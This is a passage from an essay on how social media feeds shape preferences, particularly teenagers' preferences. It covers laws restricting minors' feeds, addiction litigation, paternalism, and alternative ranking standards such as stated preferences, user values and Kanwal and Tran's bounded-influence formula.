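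In *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argues that the courts have gone further than the evidence supports. He relies on Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who says psychologists disagree about whether anyone can be addicted to social media, because there is no clear diagnostic test and much of the research depends on self-reports. She thinks "addiction" may describe the few users who can't stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not the vast majority. Masnick concludes that lawsuits and bans aimed at everyone would do little for the people who need help and would hurt the many others who benefit from social media.

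Nesi's caution seems right, and the mixed findings on time spent support it. But it weakens the case for the Los Angeles verdict less than Masnick suggests. The jury had to decide whether two companies had been negligent towards one young woman, who may belong to Nesi's small group, not whether most children are addicts. Nesi herself says that reserving the word "addiction" for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable. Her caution counts more against laws that restrict every minor's feed, if addiction is their only justification.

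Autonomy doesn't depend on the diagnosis either. If Leo wants to sleep but the feed regularly keeps him awake, he is failing to govern himself in this part of his life, even if a psychiatrist wouldn't call him an addict.

### Laws on minors' feeds

Governments have restricted minors' feeds in quite different ways.

| Place | Who it covers | What it requires | Can parents lift it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
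| New York (SAFE for Kids Act) | Under 18 | No "addictive" feeds or night-time notifications | Yes | Takes effect on 25 January 2027 |
| California (SB 976) | Under 18 | No personalised algorithmic feeds | Yes | Companies asked an appeals court to block it in September 2026 |
| European Union (Digital Services Act) | Under 18 | A high level of privacy, safety and security, and no adverts based on profiling | No | In force |
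| Australia (minimum age law) | Under 16 | No accounts on major social media platforms | No | In force since 10 December 2025 |

In New York, an addictive feed is roughly one that draws on a user's earlier likes and other behaviour (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). The state's final rules cover platforms on which such feeds are a significant part of the service (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*). Under these rules, Leo could still follow chess players and watch their videos in order. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, calls the rules unconstitutional and says that New York doesn't need to replace parents (*New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*). But the law lets parents decide, so the complaint about parents would fit Australia's law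 better.

Biometric Update's *California age verification rules can’t violate the Constitution until they’re written* reports that in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law take effect but struck down a rule hiding like counts by default, because the state had less restrictive ways to protect minors. The state must write its rules for checking ages by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, a judge again refused to block the law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, the judge sees a minor's personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not the platform's speech. Google, Meta and TikTok then took the case to the appeals court, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

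Comparing a feed to a mirror helps in deciding who is speaking, but it is misleading about whose preferences the feed shows. In the throat-singing example, the feed reflected what Ines had watched, but she had watched it largely because the feed had shown it to her. The more a company insists that its feed expresses its own editorial judgement, the harder it is for the company to claim that it only gives teenagers what they already wanted.

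The European law contains little specifically about ranking for minors. The European Commission added some detail in its guidelines of July 2025, where it advised platforms to rely more on what minors say they want and less on what they do. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the law. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law through its addictive design, including autoplay, infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations.

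Australia's law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million, but it does not address ranking. A fifteen-year-old loses her friends' posts along with the recommendations, then gets the whole feed at once when she turns sixteen. Until then, she can still watch YouTube without logging in.

Parental consent is hard to reconcile with the theories of childhood. Feinberg's right to an open future protects a child even from his parents, and a father who trades currencies himself might consent on Leo's behalf. Someone who thinks that a ranked feed endangers that future should therefore find a parent's consent insufficient. If teenagers instead need practice making decisions, Leo should have a say too. The best argument for relying on parents is that they know their child. Leo's may have noticed that he is sensible even though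 his plan is not.

### Does age alone lower the deference owed?

Leo's age is reason enough to withhold some kinds of deference to his preferences, even if he turns out to be unusually mature. A platform that optimizes its ranking for his revealed preferences is searching for whatever he will watch, at an age when he is poor at stopping and hasn't settled what he cares about. Nobody owes a fourteen-year-old that service. A company can decline to provide it without stopping him from watching anything he looks for, so the argument that teenagers need freedom hardly applies.

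Leo's age also makes his preferences weaker evidence of what will be good for him, mainly because they are likely to change. What he enjoys this week is still decent evidence of what is good for him this week, but much worse evidence about whether he should leave school.

Non-interference is harder to override. His age justifies stopping him from leaving school, and probably limiting his phone use at night, which he wants anyway. It doesn't justify taking away chess or reading his messages to find out what he thinks. The case for interfering is stronger the more options a preference would close off, and weaker the older he is, so a rule that treats him the same at nine and at seventeen will be wrong at one of those ages.

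Leo can't vote in most countries, but legislators should still consult him on laws about his own feed, because he will have to live with those laws and knows more about the subject than most of them do.

No single age fits all of this evidence. Icenogle and colleagues' results suggest giving considerable weight to what people say after careful thought once they are about 16, while continuing to help them resist temptation for longer. The results don't support a sharp change at 18, and Orben and colleagues found a sensitive period at 19. Franklin-Hall's argument gives a better reason for a fixed age. At some point a person has to take charge of her life, ready or not, and it is fairer if everyone does so at the same age. After that, a platform or a government that wants to override her choices needs a reason other than her age, such as a habit she is trying to break.

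A preference formed in adolescence shouldn't receive less deference once the person is an adult. If Leo still plays chess at thirty, it would be absurd to discount that preference because a feed taught him the game as a child. He has had years to give it up and has kept playing. Most adults, too, got their music, their politics and often their religion before they were eighteen, from people they hadn't chosen.

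## If engagement is a poor guide, what should be respected instead?

A platform that stops ranking content by what people will watch still has to rank it by something. The usual defence of recommender systems is that they estimate and supply what people prefer, and that this makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that this defence is defective because the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since contradicted. A system could therefore predict a user's choices very well without identifying which of their preferences matter to their welfare.

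Khosrowi and Beck also discuss self-fulfilling prediction, which makes this failure hard to notice. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that brings about its own truth. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives recommendations as an example. If a model predicts that someone will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, she is more likely to watch it. The prediction comes true, so the engineers see no error to correct.

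As in the throat-singing example, Ines may watch more singing only because the feed offers more of it, and better measurement can correct for that. But once the feed has changed her taste, the prediction that she likes singing is true, and better measurement won't help. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that people who build or regulate systems that steer outcomes in this way take on new responsibilities.

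None of this shows that feeds make people worse off. Jonathan Stray, a researcher interviewed in Hendrix's *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024), says that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. That is reasonable, but Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests that habit also brings people back.

The table lists five things platforms could try to respect instead of engagement and applies each to Ines, who still sings, worries about crime and scrolls until one in the morning.

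| Standard | Singing videos | Crime videos | Late-night use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she wanted when she joined | None | Few | Stop at eleven |
| What she would want after using a neutral feed | Depends on what that feed would have shown her | Depends on the same thing | Unknown |
| What she says she wants now | Many | Many | Stop at eleven |
| Her broader values | Only those that express something she values | Many if she puts safety first | No answer |
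| The changes she would endorse | Many | Fewer, if learning why she saw them would put her off | Stop at eleven |

### Preferences the feed did not produce

A platform could ask people what they like when they join and keep using their answers to rank content. In an experiment, Schleef (2026), *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, similarly measured participants' preferences before any algorithm had arranged their options. When the algorithm served only the user's interests, participants chose options with higher expected value.

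The advantage of this standard is that the platform can't have produced the preferences it cites. But a platform that followed it would never have shown Ines any throat singing, and would rank Leo's videos at fourteen by what he liked at nine. The standard also gives no protection from other companies' feeds, which may have formed a new user's tastes before she joined.

Respecting the preferences people would have had under a neutral feed still leaves room for them to grow up and change their minds. Carroll and colleagues took this approach when they defined "natural" preference shifts as those that would occur under a random feed. A real platform could keep a random group of users on a comparison feed for a year, then survey them and everyone else. This would show how the groups differed on average, but not what Ines would have come to like.

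Feeds are also probably never neutral. A random feed would mostly show people whatever others upload most. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Meta's 2020 experiment, switching to a chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

Even if researchers agreed on a baseline, that wouldn't by itself be a reason to defer to the preferences it would have produced. A baseline can be used to measure a feed's influence without being a standard for what people should prefer, just as a doctor who tests a drug against sugar pills isn't recommending sugar pills. A taste Ines acquired by chance from a random feed isn't more her own than one she acquired from a company, even though only the company has a stake in what she becomes. There is a somewhat better case for deferring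 to tastes formed by a chronological feed, because she chose the accounts in it, although a ranked feed may have introduced her to many of them.

A more modest argument for baselines is that a platform shouldn't judge its feed by approval that the feed itself produced. The platform has had less chance to influence people's earlier preferences, or the preferences of people who used something else, so these provide a check. If people would be horrified by a change under every plausible baseline, that is strong evidence against it, but mere puzzlement, which Ines would once have felt about her singing, is weak evidence.

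A stricter rule would allow influence only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. In *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems change what people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it. For a feed, it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean, because some post has to come first.

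### What platforms learn by asking

Platforms can measure stated preferences by surveying users about individual posts, as many already do. Since few people answer, a model predicts what everyone else would say, just as it predicts clicks. Stated preferences can reveal regret, which viewing time can't. But the predictions are poor. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation.

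The company also decides what to ask users. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms can try different wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to reduce misinformation, but the company was not simply deferring to what users said.

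Quality scores depend even less on individual preferences. They rate a post the same for everyone, using professional raters, software or rules about its source. A platform might also score a post higher if people who usually disagree with each other like it. These scores can be useful, but the platform needs to justify them by something other than what each user wants.

Cunningham and colleagues collected most of the public evidence on these signals from company statements, leaked documents and court filings. Their evidence that ranking by predicted engagement improves retention (keeps people coming back) covers Facebook and Instagram as well as Twitter. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed in 2018, they spent 3% less time on it after ten days, and their use was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 experiment, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook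 and 10% on Instagram over three months.

Other signals can improve a feed without driving people away. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people would call them worth their time, which cut views of misinformation by 12%. Facebook also used clicks on the X that removes a post to predict which posts people would dislike. That change raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and made inflammatory viral posts 8–10% less common.

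Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that predicted survey answers were associated with retention, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence for this. Showing that a new ranking makes people's lives better is harder still. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour what it called meaningful social interaction, a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new ranking and users who had gone without it for six months.

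### Ranking by broader values

Asking people about their values instead of about individual posts might avoid some of these problems, since values usually change more slowly than tastes. In 2025, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a system that re-ranks a person's X feed using the same 19 values as Epstein and colleagues' research. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it supports each value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the system multiplies each score by that value's weight and adds the results.

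Suppose Ines gives caring a weight of 1, wealth a weight of −0.5 and every other value 0. A post about a man who gave his lottery winnings to a hospice might score 6 for caring and 2 for wealth, for a total of 5. A good joke that expresses none of the 19 values gets 0, so the system may fill her feed with earnest posts. In the study, the re-ranked feeds expressed values more strongly overall than the originals.

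Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognize feeds ranked by their values. In one experiment, 141 American users of X saw pairs of feeds made from their own posts. One feed used X's order and the other ranked posts by a value the participant had rated highly in a questionnaire. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. In another experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weights on different values themselves. They recognized their own feed 73% of the time if they had changed one slider and 62% if they had changed more.

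These results show that the controls have a noticeable effect, but not that people preferred the new feeds. The researchers never asked about preference, and each person used the system for only one session. The researchers also found almost no correlation between the order of posts in the two feeds (0.06 on average) and concluded that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But shuffling the posts at random would also produce a correlation near zero.

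Among the 47 people who could use all 19 sliders, the average correlation between their settings and their questionnaire answers was 0.39. People's values are therefore only a partial guide to what they want to read. They also don't indicate when to stop, so a feed of posts about caring could also keep Ines awake until one in the morning.

### Changes a person would endorse

Kanwal and Tran propose judging a system's influence partly by the preferences a person ends up with. The influence passes this test if she wouldn't then strongly prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. A platform could try to measure this by showing Ines how her viewing had changed over a year and asking whether she would rather it had gone differently.

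This standard handles her singing better than the others do. She didn't want it when she joined, and no list of values would have predicted it, but she is glad it happened. However, if the feed had made Ines proud of her late nights, she would endorse those too, so, as with Christman's test, it would be better to ask her after some weeks away from the feed.

In addition to endorsement, Kanwal and Tran say that a system shouldn't, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This condition would count against a feed that left Ines believing muggings had doubled when they had fallen. It wouldn't address her late nights, since she can be proud of them without believing anything false. Kanwal and Tran also say that when it's unclear what someone wants, a system should keep that person's options open, which in the throat-singing example would mean leaving some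 cooking videos in the feed.

### A limit on influence

Another of Kanwal and Tran's conditions, "bounded influence", limits how far a system may move someone from a baseline. Let θ(t) stand for a person's preferences at step t, E for an average over the ways things might turn out, and d for a measure of distance. The gap at step t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θ(t)] under the feed, E[θ(t)] under the baseline).

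The feed must satisfy two limits:

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

Suppose θ is the probability that Ines watches a singing video when one appears, and each step is a month. Under the baseline, θ would stay at 0.10. Let δ be 0.20 and B be 0.60. One feed raises θ to 0.30 gradually, while another does so in the first month.

| Month | Gradual feed: gap | Gradual feed: total | Sudden feed: gap | Sudden feed: total |
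|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Both feeds stay within the monthly limit. The sudden feed exceeds the total limit in month four, and the gradual one does so in month five, although Ines's taste has stopped changing by then.

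The example shows two problems with the formula. First, Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so the sudden feed passes in its first month. Limiting how much the gap can grow from one month to the next would fix this. With a limit of 0.05, the gradual feed would pass and the sudden one would fail. Second, the total counts the same change again every month, so any lasting new taste will eventually use up the allowance. A hobby that Ines keeps for life counts as more influence than a craze she drops by Easter.

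Averaging can also hide an influence. If a feed were equally likely to raise her probability to 0.20 or lower it to 0, the average would still be 0.10 and the gap would be zero. A feed that pushed people towards opposite extremes could also produce a zero gap for the same reason.

The formula's result also depends on the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor in education. If the baseline were a year spent living next door to a throat singer, the gap might disappear. They also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. A new feed that helped Ines get to bed by eleven would move her away from her baseline, and the formula would count that against the feed. A company could still use a limit of this kind to flag changes that need a closer look, but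 not to determine whether those changes are bad.

### Rules for adults' feeds

Legislators have mostly avoided choosing among these standards. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means using software to infer things such as a person's interests from her personal data. A feed without profiling could show posts in chronological order or show everyone the most popular ones. The rule lets Ines stop a company from tailoring videos to her, but she might lose the recommended singers as well as the mugging videos.

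The same law bans platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with a broader ban. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the existing rule covers only online platforms and excludes practices covered by older consumer and data-protection laws. The new rule would apply to every trader with an online interface, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements. The European Parliament and the member states' governments haven't yet taken positions on the proposal. Both bans concern interfaces, so they apply more easily to a hidden "off" button than to a formula that has learned to show Ines frightening videos at midnight.

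The proposal also addresses addictive design. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that this term had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before this autumn. The proposal would let people turn off addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question whether it will protect people effectively. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

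An internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, supports her objection. It compared two defaults for a setting that hides like counts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on. If the two groups were otherwise similar, about a third of people would keep whichever setting they were given. Letting them turn a feature off will therefore do little for them if it is on by default. But 65% of those who started with hidden counts apparently brought them back, so a regulator can't assume that everyone who leaves a feature on would be happy without it.

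### Are such rules paternalistic?

A rule is paternalistic if it overrides someone's choice for her own good. Locking adults out of Instagram at midnight, as Meta's settlement would do to teenagers, would be paternalistic towards a nurse who finishes her shift at eleven and likes watching dance videos until one. A lock that Ines sets for herself isn't paternalistic, even if she can't undo it at half past midnight, because it enforces her own decision.

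Rules that constrain platforms are often easier to defend. Suppose a law stopped companies from using people's pauses on frightening videos to choose what to show next. Ines could still search for crime videos and watch them all night. She never asked the company to use her pauses this way, so the law would override the company's choice, not hers.

However, restricting a company can also take something away from its customers. A ban on personalized feeds for adults would apply only to companies, but people who understood and wanted those feeds would lose them too. So it matters whether adults who ask for a feature can still get it. They can under the EU's required option and the proposed off switch, but not under a ban. Harm to other people, such as voters or children, might justify a ban, but its defenders would need evidence of that harm.

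The way officials count costs can also hide a judgement about how people should live. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission estimates that its proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. An hour that Ines wanted to spend asleep is a loss, but the nurse's hour isn't.

Defaults are harder to classify because somebody has to choose one. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, tells Hendrix that not making a choice is still a choice, and that ranking political and health content by engagement isn't the natural state of things. A government that required feeds without profiling as the default would override very little if people could switch back in two taps. There is no more reason to think the company's default represents what users want, and the company profits from it.

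Schleef found that participants were willing to pay for better recommendations but underestimated how much they would gain from them. This is a good reason to let people try another feed for a month before they choose. It is a much weaker reason for firmer rules that choose for them, since someone who has tried both feeds and gone back to the first knows what they are giving up.
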